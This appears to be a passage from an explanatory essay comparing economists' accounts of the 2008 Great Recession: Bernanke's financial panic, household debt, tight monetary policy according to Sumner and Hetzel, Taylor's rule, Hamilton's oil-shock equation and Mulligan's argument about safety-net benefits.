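The credit label is open to question, since interest rates on credit card debt and corporate bonds might have risen because cardholders and companies had become riskier. Bernanke thinks investors' fear is the better explanation, because the factor rose and fell within months, while people's finances change slowly. The rates on consumer and corporate credit also moved almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, although households and companies were in quite different financial shape.

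He predicted each of eleven monthly economic indicators from its own values in the previous two months. He then added a pair of factors, using their values in the same month and the previous two. The F statistics in the table measure how much this improved the predictions. Irrelevant data would typically produce a value near 1, and would produce a value above roughly 3 less than 1% of the time.

Bernanke also ran simulations starting in 2006. Each used one factor and the model's own predictions instead of the indicator's actual past values. The last two columns give the correlation between the simulated and actual paths.

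| Indicator | F, panic factors | F, balance-sheet factors | Correlation, housing factor alone | Correlation, credit factor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 3.58 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Industrial production | 5.82 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Employment outside construction | 4.65 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Unemployment | 7.67 | 1.69 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Consumer spending on durable goods | 5.34 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
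| Retail sales | 9.19 | 1.77 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Orders for capital goods | 5.34 | 1.86 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Housing starts | 1.37 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

The panic factors clearly improved predictions for nine of the eleven indicators, all except housing starts and inflation. The balance-sheet factors added little to any of the predictions. The result held when Bernanke attributed to housing all the movement it shared with the other groups.

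He also repeated the test with simpler measures. For the panic, he used the excess bond premium, the extra interest companies pay on their bonds after allowing for the risk of default. For housing, he used house prices and the share of mortgages at least three months overdue. The bond premium was again the best predictor, and house prices were a weak one. But overdue mortgages significantly improved the predictions for eight of the eleven indicators, much better than the housing factor had done. People who lose their jobs stop paying their mortgages, so part of this link may come from the recession causing missed payments. Still, household finances look much more relevant here than in the main test.

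### What the forecasts can show about cause

Bernanke fitted the equations to the same seven years he was predicting, and they use financial data from the month being predicted, so these predictions are not forecasts in the everyday sense. They measure how closely the economy moved with each factor, over a period with only one severe panic and one deep recession. They do not estimate how many jobs or how much output was lost because of the panic.

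Even if rising yields on risky bonds predicted recessions perfectly, they might not cause them, because investors sell these bonds when they expect a recession. Bernanke thinks this is an unlikely explanation for the 2008 panic, because he doubts that investors suddenly came to expect a much deeper downturn. He also points out that the panic came before the worst of the recession and ended before the recovery. This timing supports his view, but the government and the Federal Reserve were intervening in many ways during the same months, so the recovery may have had other causes.

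The test is also much better at detecting fast-moving causes than slow ones. Household debt builds up and shrinks over years, so it can do great damage without matching the monthly ups and downs of output. In the discussion of the paper, the economist Jay Shambaugh said the design was unlikely to find a strong role for household finances. He added that Bernanke's credit measures would look just as unimportant in a study like Mian and Sufi's, which compares places, because those measures are the same everywhere. Bernanke replied that house prices and overdue mortgages had varied a good deal over the period.

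Household debt does look important over longer periods. Rajan cited research by David Aikman and others, who estimate that the rise in US household debt between 2004 and 2007 can explain a fall in GDP of 3.5 to 5.8 percentage points, around half the shortfall from its earlier trend. Bernanke accepts that his results do not rule out a large role for household debt. He concludes that the panic was "probably the main reason" the recession was unusually deep, but said in the discussion that he only hoped to reject the idea that the panic was irrelevant. His evidence supports that more modest claim.

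### Krugman's objection and Bernanke's reply

Krugman was not persuaded, partly because he distrusts this kind of statistical exercise unless he can see the same effect in figures for actual spending. He pointed out that house prices and house building began to fall long before the panic. Krugman (2018) estimates that the collapse in house building took about 4 percentage points off GDP directly, and that the loss of housing wealth reduced spending by perhaps another 2 per cent of GDP. He thought these two effects were large enough to explain the whole recession. A credit crunch should reduce business investment, but that fell only about as much as in the early 2000s, and businesses always cut investment when the economy shrinks. He could not see how the panic had reduced spending enough to be the main cause.

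Bernanke answered in a post for Brookings that a panic also affects firms and households that are not looking for a loan. A company that may need credit in a few months will save cash now, and the quickest way is to lay people off. Workers who fear for their jobs, and know they could not borrow if they lost them, put off buying cars.

He then gave annualised growth rates for the main types of spending. Business investment grew at almost 8 per cent from the start of 2006 to the third quarter of 2007, while house prices were falling, and it was still growing slowly a year later. It then shrank at an average rate of 20 per cent from the last quarter of 2008 to the middle of 2009. Spending on durable goods held up through 2006 and 2007, then fell at a rate of 26 per cent in the last quarter of 2008. Exports and imports both shrank at a rate of nearly 24 per cent over that quarter and the next.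 Even house building, which was already declining, fell faster, at rates of 34 and 33 per cent in those two quarters.

These figures show that almost every kind of spending collapsed during the panic, but not that the panic caused each collapse. A company that cuts investment because it has lost customers looks the same in the data as one that cuts it because it has lost credit.

Krugman replied in The New York Times' *Steeper Versus Deeper (Wonkish)* (2018) that Bernanke had explained the speed of the economy's fall but not its depth. Unemployment averaged 9.6 per cent in 2010 and 8.9 per cent in 2011, long after credit markets had calmed. Dean Baker, in a post for the Washington think tank CEPR (2018), likewise argued that the crisis had only hastened a fall in house prices that was well under way.

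In a later post on an economics forum, *How important was the financial panic*, Bernanke argued that a slower decline might also have been shallower, because the economy would have had time to adjust and the Federal Reserve might not have run out of room to cut interest rates so soon. A credit crunch can also do lasting harm by preventing new businesses from starting. The other factors that slowed the recovery, such as the limit on rate cuts, would have done so whatever had caused the recession.

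The economist Brad DeLong pointed out that house building fell by 3.3 per cent of the economy's potential output between 2005 and the end of 2007, which is most of the 4-point decline that Krugman cites. Yet there was no recession in those years, because exports and business investment grew to fill the gap. The direct loss of building work therefore cannot explain the collapse of late 2008. Housing's effect on household spending is harder to dismiss, because it may have taken longer to build up.

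Two of Bernanke's other arguments are weaker than they look. The first relies on a conditional forecast that the Federal Reserve's staff made in August 2008. They predicted that if house prices fell by about as much as they eventually did, unemployment would peak at 6.7 per cent. It reached 10 per cent, and Bernanke attributes the difference to the panic. But the staff's model may also have underestimated how sharply indebted households cut their spending. Bob Tetlow, a Federal Reserve economist, later ran the model with the actual path of its financial variables, and it still predicted much too small a rise in unemployment. His test shows that the model was missing something but doesn't establish what it was.

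Bernanke also argued that a U.S. housing bust could not explain a recession that hit so many countries at once. That is a fair point about countries like Germany, but Spain and Ireland had housing busts of their own.

Krugman and Bernanke do agree that the government was right to rescue the financial system, because letting it collapse might have been far worse.

### Firms whose banks were in trouble

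Comparing firms can show more directly whether a loss of credit destroyed jobs. Chodorow-Reich (2014), in *The Employment Effects of Credit Market Disruptions*, matched the borrowing records of about 2,000 nonfinancial companies with confidential data on their employment. Companies were seven times as likely to borrow from their previous lender as they would have been if past relationships did not matter, and a company whose bank got into trouble in 2008 could not easily borrow elsewhere.

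He therefore compared companies that had borrowed from healthier banks before the crisis with those that had borrowed from weaker ones. He measured a bank's health in several ways, including how much it cut lending to its other customers, how closely it had worked with Lehman, and how far its share price moved with the value of mortgage securities. The banks' problems had started outside corporate lending, so a bank's losses should have had little to do with the quality of the companies it lent to.

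Companies with weaker banks were less likely to get a loan after Lehman failed, paid more if they did, and cut more jobs over the following year. Chodorow-Reich (2014) reports that a large improvement in the lender's health (two standard deviations) raised a company's employment by 4.75 percentage points. The effect was strong at small and medium-sized companies, but he could not detect any at the largest, which can more easily raise money elsewhere.

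The weaker banks do not seem to have had weaker customers. The two sets of companies operated in industries and counties with almost identical job losses, and the weaker banks' customers had done no worse in the 2001 recession. The similar job losses also make it unlikely that local housing busts explain the difference.

Chodorow-Reich estimates that the loss of credit explains between a third and a half of the jobs lost at small and medium-sized companies in his sample in the year after Lehman's failure. The estimate applies only to those companies, not to national job losses. It also assumes that companies with the healthiest banks lost no jobs because of the credit crunch, so it has the same missing-intercept problem as the county comparisons. The estimate is too low if those banks also cut their lending, but it could be too high if their customers took business from struggling rivals,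 a possibility Chodorow-Reich acknowledges in *Online Appendix to The Employment Effects of Credit Market Disruptions*.

The study is better evidence that credit mattered than that panic did. A bank may stop lending because its own lenders have withdrawn their funding or because it has lost money on mortgages, and Bernanke counts mortgage losses among the balance-sheet effects.

Other comparisons of this kind mostly agree. Bernanke cites a study which found that, among companies with long-term debt, those that happened to have a lot of it falling due during the crisis cut investment much more than the rest. But Kathleen Kahle and René Stulz found that in the early stages of the crisis, companies dependent on banks did not cut investment more than similar companies.

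### How to tell the two accounts apart

Gertler and Gilchrist come closest to directly comparing house prices and banking distress, and their estimates give both large roles. But they attribute nearly all the job losses up to the end of 2008 to house prices, while Bernanke's panic factors track the collapse that autumn. The results differ partly because Gertler and Gilchrist assume that banking distress takes a quarter to affect jobs, and Bernanke does not. If companies laid people off to save cash within weeks of Lehman's failure, as Bernanke believes, Gertler and Gilchrist's method would attribute some of those layoffs to other causes.

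Better evidence would come from cases where one of the two causes was present without the other. In Germany, Commerzbank lost heavily on its international trading and cut its lending at home. Kilian Huber found that output and employment suffered for years in the companies and regions that depended on the bank. German households had not caused those losses, so the case shows that a loss of credit can do serious damage by itself. Japan may be the opposite case. A contributor to the forum where Bernanke posted noted that Japan's property and share bubble burst in 1990–91, but its economy did not contract until a run on short-term funding in 1997–98. But that run coincided with a wider Asian financial crisis, which could have hurt Japan in other ways.

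If household debt caused the recession, job losses within the United States should depend on where a company's customers live. If the panic caused it, they should depend on who lends to the company or its customers. Car sales are a useful test because most buyers need a loan. Mian and Sufi found that dealers lost jobs mainly in counties with high household debt. But Efraim Benmelech and colleagues, whom Bernanke also cites, found that sales fell further in counties where buyers had relied on finance companies, which lost their funding when the market for asset-backed commercial paper collapsed. Separating the two effects would require comparing counties with similar household debts but different lenders, and counties with similar lenders but different debts.

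Evidence from debt relief fits more than one explanation. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel found that reducing what homeowners owed did not raise their spending, but supporting their incomes did. One would expect this if banks were refusing to lend against the extra home equity, but it also fits Kaplan and colleagues' simulation, in which families had cut back because they were poorer.

It may take both accounts to explain some of the job losses. Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller found that when local consumers cut their spending, heavily indebted companies laid off more workers than other companies facing the same loss of demand. The extra layoffs happened because customers were buying less and because these companies' finances were too weak to keep staff on until sales recovered.

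## The case that monetary policy caused it

The household-debt account depends on the central bank having failed to make up for the spending that households cut. Scott Sumner, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, and Robert Hetzel, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond during the crisis, think that failure mattered most. In their view, the Federal Reserve kept money too tight in 2008, which reduced total dollar spending and turned a mild recession into a severe one. In *What really happened in 2008?*, Sumner guesses that fewer than 1 per cent of economists agree with him.

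Nominal GDP, the total spending on output in current dollars, had grown by about 5 per cent a year before the recession, but it fell by more than 3 per cent between the spring of 2008 and the spring of 2009. Sumner and Erdmann (2020), in *Housing Policy, Monetary Policy, and the Great Recession*, explain that such a fall does damage because most wages and debts are fixed in dollars. A firm with sales of $100 million might expect $105 million next year and commit to $102 million in wages and loan payments. If sales drop to $97 million instead, it has to lay people off or miss payments. When this happens to firms everywhere, unemployment and defaults rise together, and banks that were sound a year earlier get into trouble.

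Sumner and his co-author, the housing researcher Kevin Erdmann, support this with a comparison of house building and unemployment:

| Month | Housing starts, annual rate | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2006 | 2.30 million | 4.7% |
| April 2008 | 1.01 million | 5.0% |
| October 2009 | 0.53 million | 10.0% |

Construction fell by more than half in the first 27 months of the decline, but unemployment hardly moved because other industries took on workers. Unemployment doubled only after April 2008, when dollar spending was falling. House prices in Texas, which had no bubble, also held up until mid-2008 and then started to slip.

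The table is good evidence that lost building work did not cause the collapse, which was also DeLong's point. It is weaker evidence against the household-debt account, in which indebted homeowners cut their spending and the damage grows as house prices fall. Sumner and Erdmann also cite an official study that traced more than 86 per cent of bank failures from 2008 to 2011 mainly to commercial loans. But that count of failed banks leaves out investment banks such as Lehman and the large banks that the government rescued.

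### Why a low interest rate can go with tight money

Sumner and Hetzel argue that the Federal Reserve's rate cuts, which had reached 2 per cent by the end of April 2008, do not show that money was easy, because a rate is high or low only in comparison with the natural rate of interest, the rate that would keep the economy steady. In a slump people want to save more and invest less, so the natural rate falls. If it drops from 4 per cent to 0 while the central bank cuts from 4 to 2, policy has become 2 points tighter despite the cut. In a passage quoted in Sumner's blog post *Hetzel on monetary policy during 2008:Q3* (TheMoneyIllusion), Hetzel blames the recession on rate cuts that lagged the natural rate in this way. Rates were also close to zero in the Great Depression, which fits Milton Friedman's general point from 1997 that "low interest rates are generally a sign that money has been tight."

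Nobody can observe the natural rate, however. In *What the Fed Needs to Do to Control Inflation*, Hetzel (2024) infers it from what happened later. From 2009 to 2016 the Federal Reserve's rate averaged 1.24 percentage points below inflation, and inflation stayed at about 1.5 per cent. He argues that inflation would have risen if the rate had been below its natural level. He concludes that the natural rate must have been negative, and that a rate of 2 per cent with inflation at 2 per cent was too high. This is reasonable if one accepts his theory of inflation, but it is better evidence about the years after the recession than about the summer of 2008.

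Sumner prefers to judge monetary policy by nominal GDP. He and Erdmann point out that Bernanke, in a 2003 speech, also recommended judging it by nominal GDP growth and inflation, because interest rates are misleading. Inflation can be misleading too, since an oil shock raises prices even while demand is weakening. Because policy takes time to work, Sumner looks at expected spending rather than current spending. In the comments on a post for the economics website Econlib (2016), he wrote that the Federal Reserve should always buy enough assets to keep its own year-ahead forecast of nominal GDP on a 5 per cent growth path.

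He thinks a forecast from a market where investors bet on future nominal GDP would be better still. No such market existed in 2008, so he relies on share prices and on the yield gap between ordinary Treasury bonds and inflation-protected ones, known as TIPS. If an ordinary five-year bond pays 3 per cent and a protected one pays 1.77 per cent plus inflation, the two pay the same when inflation is 1.23 per cent. That gap, or spread, roughly measures the inflation investors expect.

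He does not think economists can do better by making their own predictions, and he gives little credit to those who predicted the recession. In a post for Econlib, he imagines two economists watching someone roll a die. One predicts a 1 or a 2, the other predicts a 3, 4, 5 or 6, and the die comes up 2. The second economist made the better prediction, even though it turned out to be wrong. One reader objected that the analogy works only if recessions are as random as dice. Whether they are is the point in dispute, and a single recession cannot settle it.

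### The decisions of 2008

The Federal Reserve did not cut its interest rate between April and October 2008. Oil had risen to $134 a barrel in June, and consumer price inflation was approaching 4 per cent on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, though it was only a little over 2 per cent excluding food and energy. Members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets the rate, worried that the public would come to expect high inflation, and in August they generally thought their next move would be an increase. But the economy was already weakening. Hetzel calculates that consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, shrank at an annual rate of 5.4 per cent from July to September, and employers cut 267,000 jobs in August.

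The committee met on 16 September, the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, and kept the rate at 2 per cent, as New York Fed staff had recommended four days earlier in the *FRBNY Blackbook* (2008). The Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2008) cited weaker growth and tight credit, but also concern about high inflation. Sumner and Erdmann note that the five-year TIPS spread, a measure of the inflation investors expect, was only 1.23 per cent that day, well below the 2 per cent that officials were implicitly aiming for. In his memoir, quoted by Sumner in a post for Econlib (2015), Bernanke called the decision "certainly a mistake".

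In early October the committee cut the rate to 1.5 per cent. On 9 October the Federal Reserve also began paying banks interest on the reserves they kept with it. This gave banks a reason to hold the money that its emergency lending was creating, which stopped that money from pushing market interest rates down. Sumner and Erdmann think the interest payments cancelled out the rate cut. Share prices fell by 24 per cent in the first ten days of October. Sumner and Erdmann suggest, though they admit this is speculation, that investors had seen how tight policy was. The rate reached its floor, a range of 0 to 0.25 per cent, on 16 December (Federal Reserve, *FOMC statement*, 2008).

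The TIPS signal was less clear than it looks in hindsight. A Federal Reserve staff note written before the meeting reported that expected inflation, measured this way, was falling at all horizons, but oil prices had also dropped sharply. TIPS are also harder to sell than ordinary Treasury bonds, so in a panic their yields can rise and narrow the spread even if expected inflation hasn't changed. Sumner and Erdmann answer that a shortage of easily sold assets would itself mean money was too tight. That makes their test hard to fail, because a falling spread then counts as tight money whatever its cause.

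Hetzel's argument from timing is stronger. The recession deepened in the summer of 2008, when financial markets were fairly calm, so the panic after Lehman cannot have started it deepening. He adds that output in the euro area and Japan was already shrinking in the second quarter, while the American recession was still mild. The European Central Bank nevertheless raised its rate in July. Hetzel thinks tight money in all these places explains the pattern better than contagion from America does. But these economies had also all faced the same rise in oil prices, and the run on short-term funding had reached European banks a year earlier.

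It is also debatable how calm the summer was. In the comments on TheMoneyIllusion's *What both progressives and conservatives missed*, a reader pointed out that Bear Stearns, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had all failed or needed rescue before expected spending crashed. Sumner replied that TIPS spreads had fallen fast in the two months before Lehman failed. But he accepted as "very plausible" the reader's suggestion that a moderate fall in expected spending set off the crisis because subprime losses had already weakened the banks, which would make mortgage losses part of the cause.

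Hetzel (2016), in *What Caused the Great Recession in the Eurozone?*, acknowledges that tight money and financial disruption are inherently hard to separate because both work through financial markets. Several models can fit the same data, and economists choose between them partly by which story they find most convincing.

### Is falling nominal GDP a cause or a description?

Another reader of Sumner's blog complained that blaming a fall in spending was "no more explanatory than 'the gods are angry'". The complaint has some force, because nominal GDP growth is roughly real growth plus inflation. If prices rise by 2 per cent every year, a fall in nominal growth from 5 per cent to −3 per cent is the same thing as a fall in real growth from 3 per cent to −5 per cent. Citing the first as the cause of the second only restates the recession in nominal terms.

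Sumner agrees that the fall in spending is only the immediate cause. He claims that the Federal Reserve could have kept nominal GDP growing at 5 per cent, and that output would then have held up. Either claim could be false, so the theory is not empty. The central bank might lack the power, or spending might keep growing while output falls and prices rise faster. Sumner thinks something like the second would have happened in the Covid recession even under good monetary policy.

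The argument becomes circular if "tight money" just means slow growth in nominal GDP, because then a fall in spending counts as tight money by definition. To avoid this, its supporters need a separate measure of what the Federal Reserve did. Sumner and Erdmann propose the monetary base, which is currency plus the reserves that banks hold. The base barely grew between July 2007 and May 2008, while each dollar in it changed hands faster, so they blame the Federal Reserve's own actions for the slowdown in spending over those months. In the autumn of 2008, however, spending collapsed even though the base soared, so by this measure policy went from tight to very loose as a mild recession became severe.

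In TheMoneyIllusion's *Mike Konczal on 2008*, Sumner writes that he goes by expected nominal GDP, and that neither the monetary base nor interest rates are a good guide to what the Federal Reserve is doing. Expectations can be measured before output falls, which removes some of the circularity. But investors may expect less spending because they foresee a central bank mistake or because they foresee a bank run, and the measure doesn't show which.

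### Could the Federal Reserve have prevented it?

Most economists who reject the tight-money account doubt that the central bank could have kept spending growing with interest rates near zero. Sumner answers that rates did not fall that low until mid-December 2008. Monthly estimates that he and Erdmann cite show spending falling fastest between June and December, so the Federal Reserve had unused room to cut rates for nearly all of that time.

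But the Federal Reserve could cut rates by only 2 points before reaching zero. If the natural rate was as far below zero as Hetzel believes, cutting to zero in the summer would have helped but would not have been enough. The Federal Reserve would also have needed to buy long-term bonds with newly created money (quantitative easing) and promise to keep rates low. Hetzel says officials understood only gradually that they needed both. They would have had to adopt these unfamiliar measures in the middle of 2008, when inflation was near 4 per cent.

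Friedman, whose work Hetzel builds on, estimated that a change in money growth takes six to nine months to affect spending. On that timing, a rate cut on 16 September would have had most of its effect from the spring of 2009, when the recession was nearly over. Holding the rate from April to August would then have done more harm than the better-known decision in September. Sumner and Erdmann can reply that share prices reacted immediately and strongly to surprises from central banks in late 2008 and 2009, so some of the benefit might have come quickly.

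Sumner cites 2013 as evidence that a central bank can raise spending with rates at zero. The US budget deficit shrank that year from about $1,060 billion to $560 billion, and many Keynesian economists expected a sharp slowdown. Krugman suggested that the year would be a test of Sumner's school. Sumner reports that nominal GDP growth instead sped up, while the Federal Reserve was buying bonds and promising low rates. He also cites the 1987 stock market crash, which was almost as large as the one in 1929 but led to no slowdown after the Federal Reserve eased policy.

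These cases are evidence against the claim that central banks are powerless when interest rates are at zero, but they are less useful for understanding 2008. Deficits shrink partly because economic growth raises tax revenue, so the 2013 drop overstates how much Congress reduced spending. The Federal Reserve also didn't have to offset a run on the whole system of short-term funding in either 1987 or 2013.

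### Blaming a failure to act

Sumner holds that if the best available policy would have prevented a recession, then not following it caused the recession. Some people find it odd to say that the Federal Reserve caused the fall by failing to prevent it, even if it could have. Sumner compares the situation to a bus driver who is looking at his phone when the road bends and drives straight into a ditch. The police blame the driver, not the engineers who put a bend in the road. Sumner defends his rule as the most useful way to talk about causes, because it directs attention to things governments can change.

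The rule is sensible for assigning responsibility, and the Federal Reserve has a legal duty to pursue stable prices and high employment. But the rule doesn't apply only to monetary policy. If stricter lending rules would have prevented the housing bust, or a rescue of Lehman would have prevented the worst of the panic, then the failure to take those steps also caused the recession. Similarly, the bus wouldn't have crashed without the bend in the road, and an explanation of why it crashed there and not a mile earlier has to include the bend.

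When a reader on Econlib asked why the equilibrium interest rate had fallen, Sumner answered that it fell after the housing industry slumped. Housing is therefore part of his own account, and he disagrees with Mian and Sufi largely over whether the central bank could have kept the slump from leading to a recession. In another Econlib post (2016), he attributes the Federal Reserve's mistake to its attention to past inflation, which oil prices had pushed up.

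Hetzel (2009), in *Monetary Policy in the 2008–2009 Recession*, argues that falling housing wealth and higher energy prices started the recession, and that tight monetary policy spread and amplified these shocks. This more modest claim mostly avoids the question of whether an omission can be a cause.

### The opposite charge: rates were too low from 2002 to 2005

John Taylor of Stanford also blames the Federal Reserve, but for making money too easy several years earlier. He argued in 2007 that higher interest rates from 2002 to 2006 would have meant less house building, lower house prices and steadier growth. His benchmark is a formula, now called the Taylor rule, that he had published in 1993:

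*interest rate* = 2 + *inflation* + 0.5 × (*inflation* − 2) + 0.5 × *output gap*

The first 2 is the average interest rate after inflation, which the rule treats as constant. The second 2 is the inflation target. The output gap is the percentage by which real GDP is above its trend, and it is negative when GDP is below trend.

In the third quarter of 2003, inflation without food and energy was 1.3 per cent. If output was on trend, the rule gives 2 + 1.3 − 0.35, or 2.95 per cent. The actual rate was 1 per cent, so on this reckoning it was almost 2 points too low. The answer depends heavily on what one puts in, as these alternatives show:

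| Inflation | Assumed output gap | Weight on the gap | Rate under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 0 | 0.5 | 2.95% |
| 1.3% | −2% | 0.5 | 1.95% |
| 1.3% | −2% | 1 | 0.95% |
| 2.0% | −2% | 0.5 | 3.00% |

With output 2 per cent below trend and a weight of 1 on the output gap, the rule gives almost exactly the interest rate the Federal Reserve set.

Applied to the summer of 2008, the same formula contradicts Sumner and Hetzel. With inflation at 2.2 per cent and output 2 per cent below trend, it gives 3.3 per cent, which would make the actual rate of 2 per cent too low. Hetzel answers that the natural rate is not constant. If it had fallen to −2 per cent, replacing the first 2 in the formula with that number gives −0.7 per cent. Whether policy in 2008 was too loose or too tight therefore depends on the natural rate, which economists can only estimate.

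Taylor's supporters point to the close relationship between interest rates and housing. Peter Ireland and Darko Oračić, in Economics21's *Government Policy Mistakes Led to the Great Recession*, show that house building surged from 2003 to 2005 after a period of very low rates, and fell in 2007 and 2008 after rates had risen. They conclude that policy was first too loose and then too tight, so the two charges are compatible. But their evidence comes from one boom and one bust, during which many other things changed.

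Sumner and Erdmann accept that policy was somewhat stimulative in those years but, like Bernanke, think its role has been exaggerated. Nominal GDP growth peaked at 6 to 7 per cent, much as it had in the 1990s, and inflation excluding food and energy averaged close to 2 per cent. Mortgages depend mostly on long-term rates, which fell between 2004 and 2006 even as the Federal Reserve raised its own rate from 1 to 5.25 per cent. Ireland and Oračić reply that mortgage lenders borrow for short periods to make long loans, so low short-term rates make lending more profitable. It is perhaps hardest for Taylor to explain why Texas had no bubble when it had the same interest rates as California.

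### A shortage of houses

Contrary to most economists, Erdmann and Sumner argue that house prices rose during the boom mainly because a few rich cities did not allow enough building, and that excess lending was secondary. They call Boston, New York, Los Angeles, San Diego, San Francisco and San Jose "closed-access" cities. As well-paid workers competed for the limited number of homes there, rents rose, and buyers paid more for houses because they expected rents to keep rising. Differences in rent explained almost none of the variation in price-to-rent ratios between metropolitan areas in 1991, but about a third of it by 2007.

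People who could not afford these cities, or who had sold a house there at a large profit, moved to places like Phoenix and pushed up prices. The number moving from Los Angeles to Phoenix each year rose from about 7,500 in 2002 to 19,600 in 2005. Debt per person in Arizona did not start to outpace the rest of the country until the end of 2005, when prices were near their peak. If lending had driven the boom, debt should have risen first. Sumner and Erdmann also find no signs of overbuilding. In 2005, the states where construction employment had grown most had fewer empty rental homes than the others.

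The shortage explains well why San Francisco is more expensive than Austin, which built freely and had no price spike, but it explains the timing less well. Rents kept rising after 2006 while house prices fell, so Sumner and Erdmann need tight money and, later, stricter lending standards to explain the bust. An extra 12,000 people a year is also small for a metropolitan area of more than three million. And a shortage does not rule out easy credit as a cause. Mian and Sufi argue that if cheap loans increased demand everywhere, prices would still rise most in the cities that could not respond by building.

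Sumner and Erdmann argue that the mistaken belief in a bubble also helps explain the tight money. Officials who thought house prices had to fall were slow to see a housing slump as a warning. In March 2006 Bernanke told the committee that the economy needed to slow down and that a weaker housing market would slow it. At the September 2007 meeting, members mentioned moral hazard (the worry that rescuing risk-takers encourages more risk) 25 times. Donald Kohn, the vice chairman, felt he had to warn his colleagues against keeping rates high to teach lenders a lesson. They still cut the rate that day, so the belief did not stop them from acting in 2007. The minutes from the summer of 2008 suggest that inflation worried them more.

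## The case for oil prices and labour supply

The rise in oil prices that worried the Federal Reserve in the summer of 2008 also left households with less to spend on everything else. James Hamilton, of the University of California, San Diego, thinks this turned slow growth into a recession. Casey Mulligan of the University of Chicago blames government benefits that made work less rewarding. Lee Ohanian of the University of California, Los Angeles, has measured which part of the economy went wrong and concludes that it was the labour market.

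### Hamilton's oil equation

Oil averaged $72 a barrel in August 2007 and $134 in June 2008. Hamilton (2009), in *Causes and Consequences of the Oil Shock of 2007–08*, attributes the rise to strong world demand and stagnant production. People can't quickly change how far they drive to work, so they buy nearly as much petrol as before and cut back elsewhere. If energy takes 5 per cent of a household's budget and its price rises by 20 per cent, buying the same amount takes another 1 per cent of the budget. Energy's share of American consumer spending was a little over 4 per cent in 2002 and almost twice that in 2008.

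Earlier oil shocks reduced spending by more than this arithmetic implies, mainly because people put off buying cars. Car workers then lost income and cut their spending. Something similar happened in 2008. From May to July, sales of American-made sport utility vehicles were more than 25 per cent lower than a year earlier and sales of American-made cars were 7 per cent lower, but sales of imported cars were 10 per cent higher. A general loss of income would have reduced sales of all three.

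To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Hamilton used an equation he had published in 2003 and fitted to data from 1949 to 2001:

*growth* = 0.98 + 0.22*g*₁ + 0.10*g*₂ − 0.08*g*₃ − 0.15*g*₄ − 0.024*o*₁ − 0.021*o*₂ − 0.018*o*₃ − 0.042*o*₄

Growth is the percentage change in real GDP over one quarter, and *g*₁ to *g*₄ are its values in the four previous quarters. Each *o* term measures the oil shock in one of those quarters as the percentage by which the oil price exceeded its highest level of the previous three years, or zero if it set no new high. If oil rises 10 per cent above its old high in one quarter, the equation lowers predicted growth in the next four quarters by 0.24, 0.21, 0.18 and 0.42 percentage points. That is about 1 per cent of GDP in all, before counting any further effects through the *g* terms.

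Hamilton then made a conditional forecast from the third quarter of 2007, using GDP up to that point and the oil prices of the following year, but no information about house prices, banks or Lehman Brothers. The equation predicted GDP in the third and fourth quarters of 2008 quite accurately.

He also estimated how fast the economy would have grown without the oil shock. For comparison, he used a model by Olivier Blanchard and Jordi Galí, fitted to data from 1984 onwards, in which oil matters much less. The figures are annual growth rates:

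| Period | Actual | Leaving out the fall in car output | No oil shock, Blanchard and Galí | No oil shock, Hamilton's equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four quarters to 2008 Q3 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| Five quarters to 2008 Q4 | −0.7% | 0.0% | −0.2% | 3.2% |

By the end of 2008, the oil shock had reduced GDP by about 0.6 per cent on Blanchard and Galí's estimates and 4.9 per cent on Hamilton's. Output fell by 3.8 per cent in the whole recession, so oil explains either less than a fifth of a fall that size or more than all of it. Hamilton himself finds the larger result "hard to believe", since the economy has become less sensitive to oil and the housing bust must have mattered. His estimate implies that without the oil shock the economy would have grown by 4.2 per cent, a boom, during a housing slump.

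The equation's success also depends on the period. From 2007 to 2008 its mean squared error was 45 per cent lower than that of a forecast based only on past growth. From late 2001 to 2008 it did no better than that simple forecast, because it predicted a weakness in 2005 and 2006 that did not occur. The GDP figures it matched so well were also early estimates, which understated the fall in the last quarter of 2008.

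Hamilton also makes a more modest claim, which is easier to defend, that without the oil shock the economy would have grown slowly in the year to September 2008 and not gone into recession. The fall in house building took 0.94 percentage points off growth in the year before the recession and 0.89 points in its first year, so something else must have got worse. Alan Blinder of Princeton, one of two economists who commented on the study, agreed and suggested dating the recession from Lehman's failure. But most of the loss of output came after that failure. Hamilton thinks the weaker economy helped raise mortgage defaults to the point where investors doubted the whole financial system, though he says it is conjecture whether the crisis would otherwise have been avoided.

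The other commentator, Lutz Kilian, questioned whether the rise in the oil price should count as a shock. The price rose because the world economy was booming, and a boom abroad also helps American exporters, so past data cannot show the effect of higher oil prices alone. Kilian still thought that oil and other commodities had played an important part in the recession, but as a symptom of deeper changes in supply and demand.

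### Mulligan's case against the safety net

Mulligan begins with what people gain by working, which is their pay minus the benefits they lose. Someone who could earn $700 a week, or get $91 in benefits without a job, gains $609 by working. If the benefits double to $182, the gain falls by 15 per cent, to $518.

The example uses the averages in Mulligan (2011), *Means-Tested Subsidies and Economic Performance Since 2007*. He estimates that benefits replaced about 13 per cent of a jobless person's potential earnings before the recession and 26 per cent by late 2009. He counts unemployment insurance, food stamps and similar programmes, as well as debts that lenders forgave, because borrowers who earn more get less forgiven. The total value of these benefits almost tripled, while the number of people aged 25 to 64 without work rose by only 22 per cent, so most of the increase came from larger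 benefits per person.

Mulligan put this change into a simple model economy with no banks and held everything else on trend. Hours worked in the model fell by about 10 per cent in two years, matching the actual fall relative to trend. Consumption fell by less than hours, and output per hour rose, as in the data. But the 10 per cent depends on Mulligan's assumption of a labour supply elasticity of 1, which means roughly that people offer 1 per cent less work when the reward for it falls by 1 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, hours fall by 5 per cent and benefits account for only half the decline.

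His 2012 book, *The Redistribution Recession*, gives a share in that range. According to a review in City Journal, he concludes that the expanded programmes were responsible for "half, and probably more" of the drop in working hours during 2008 and 2009.

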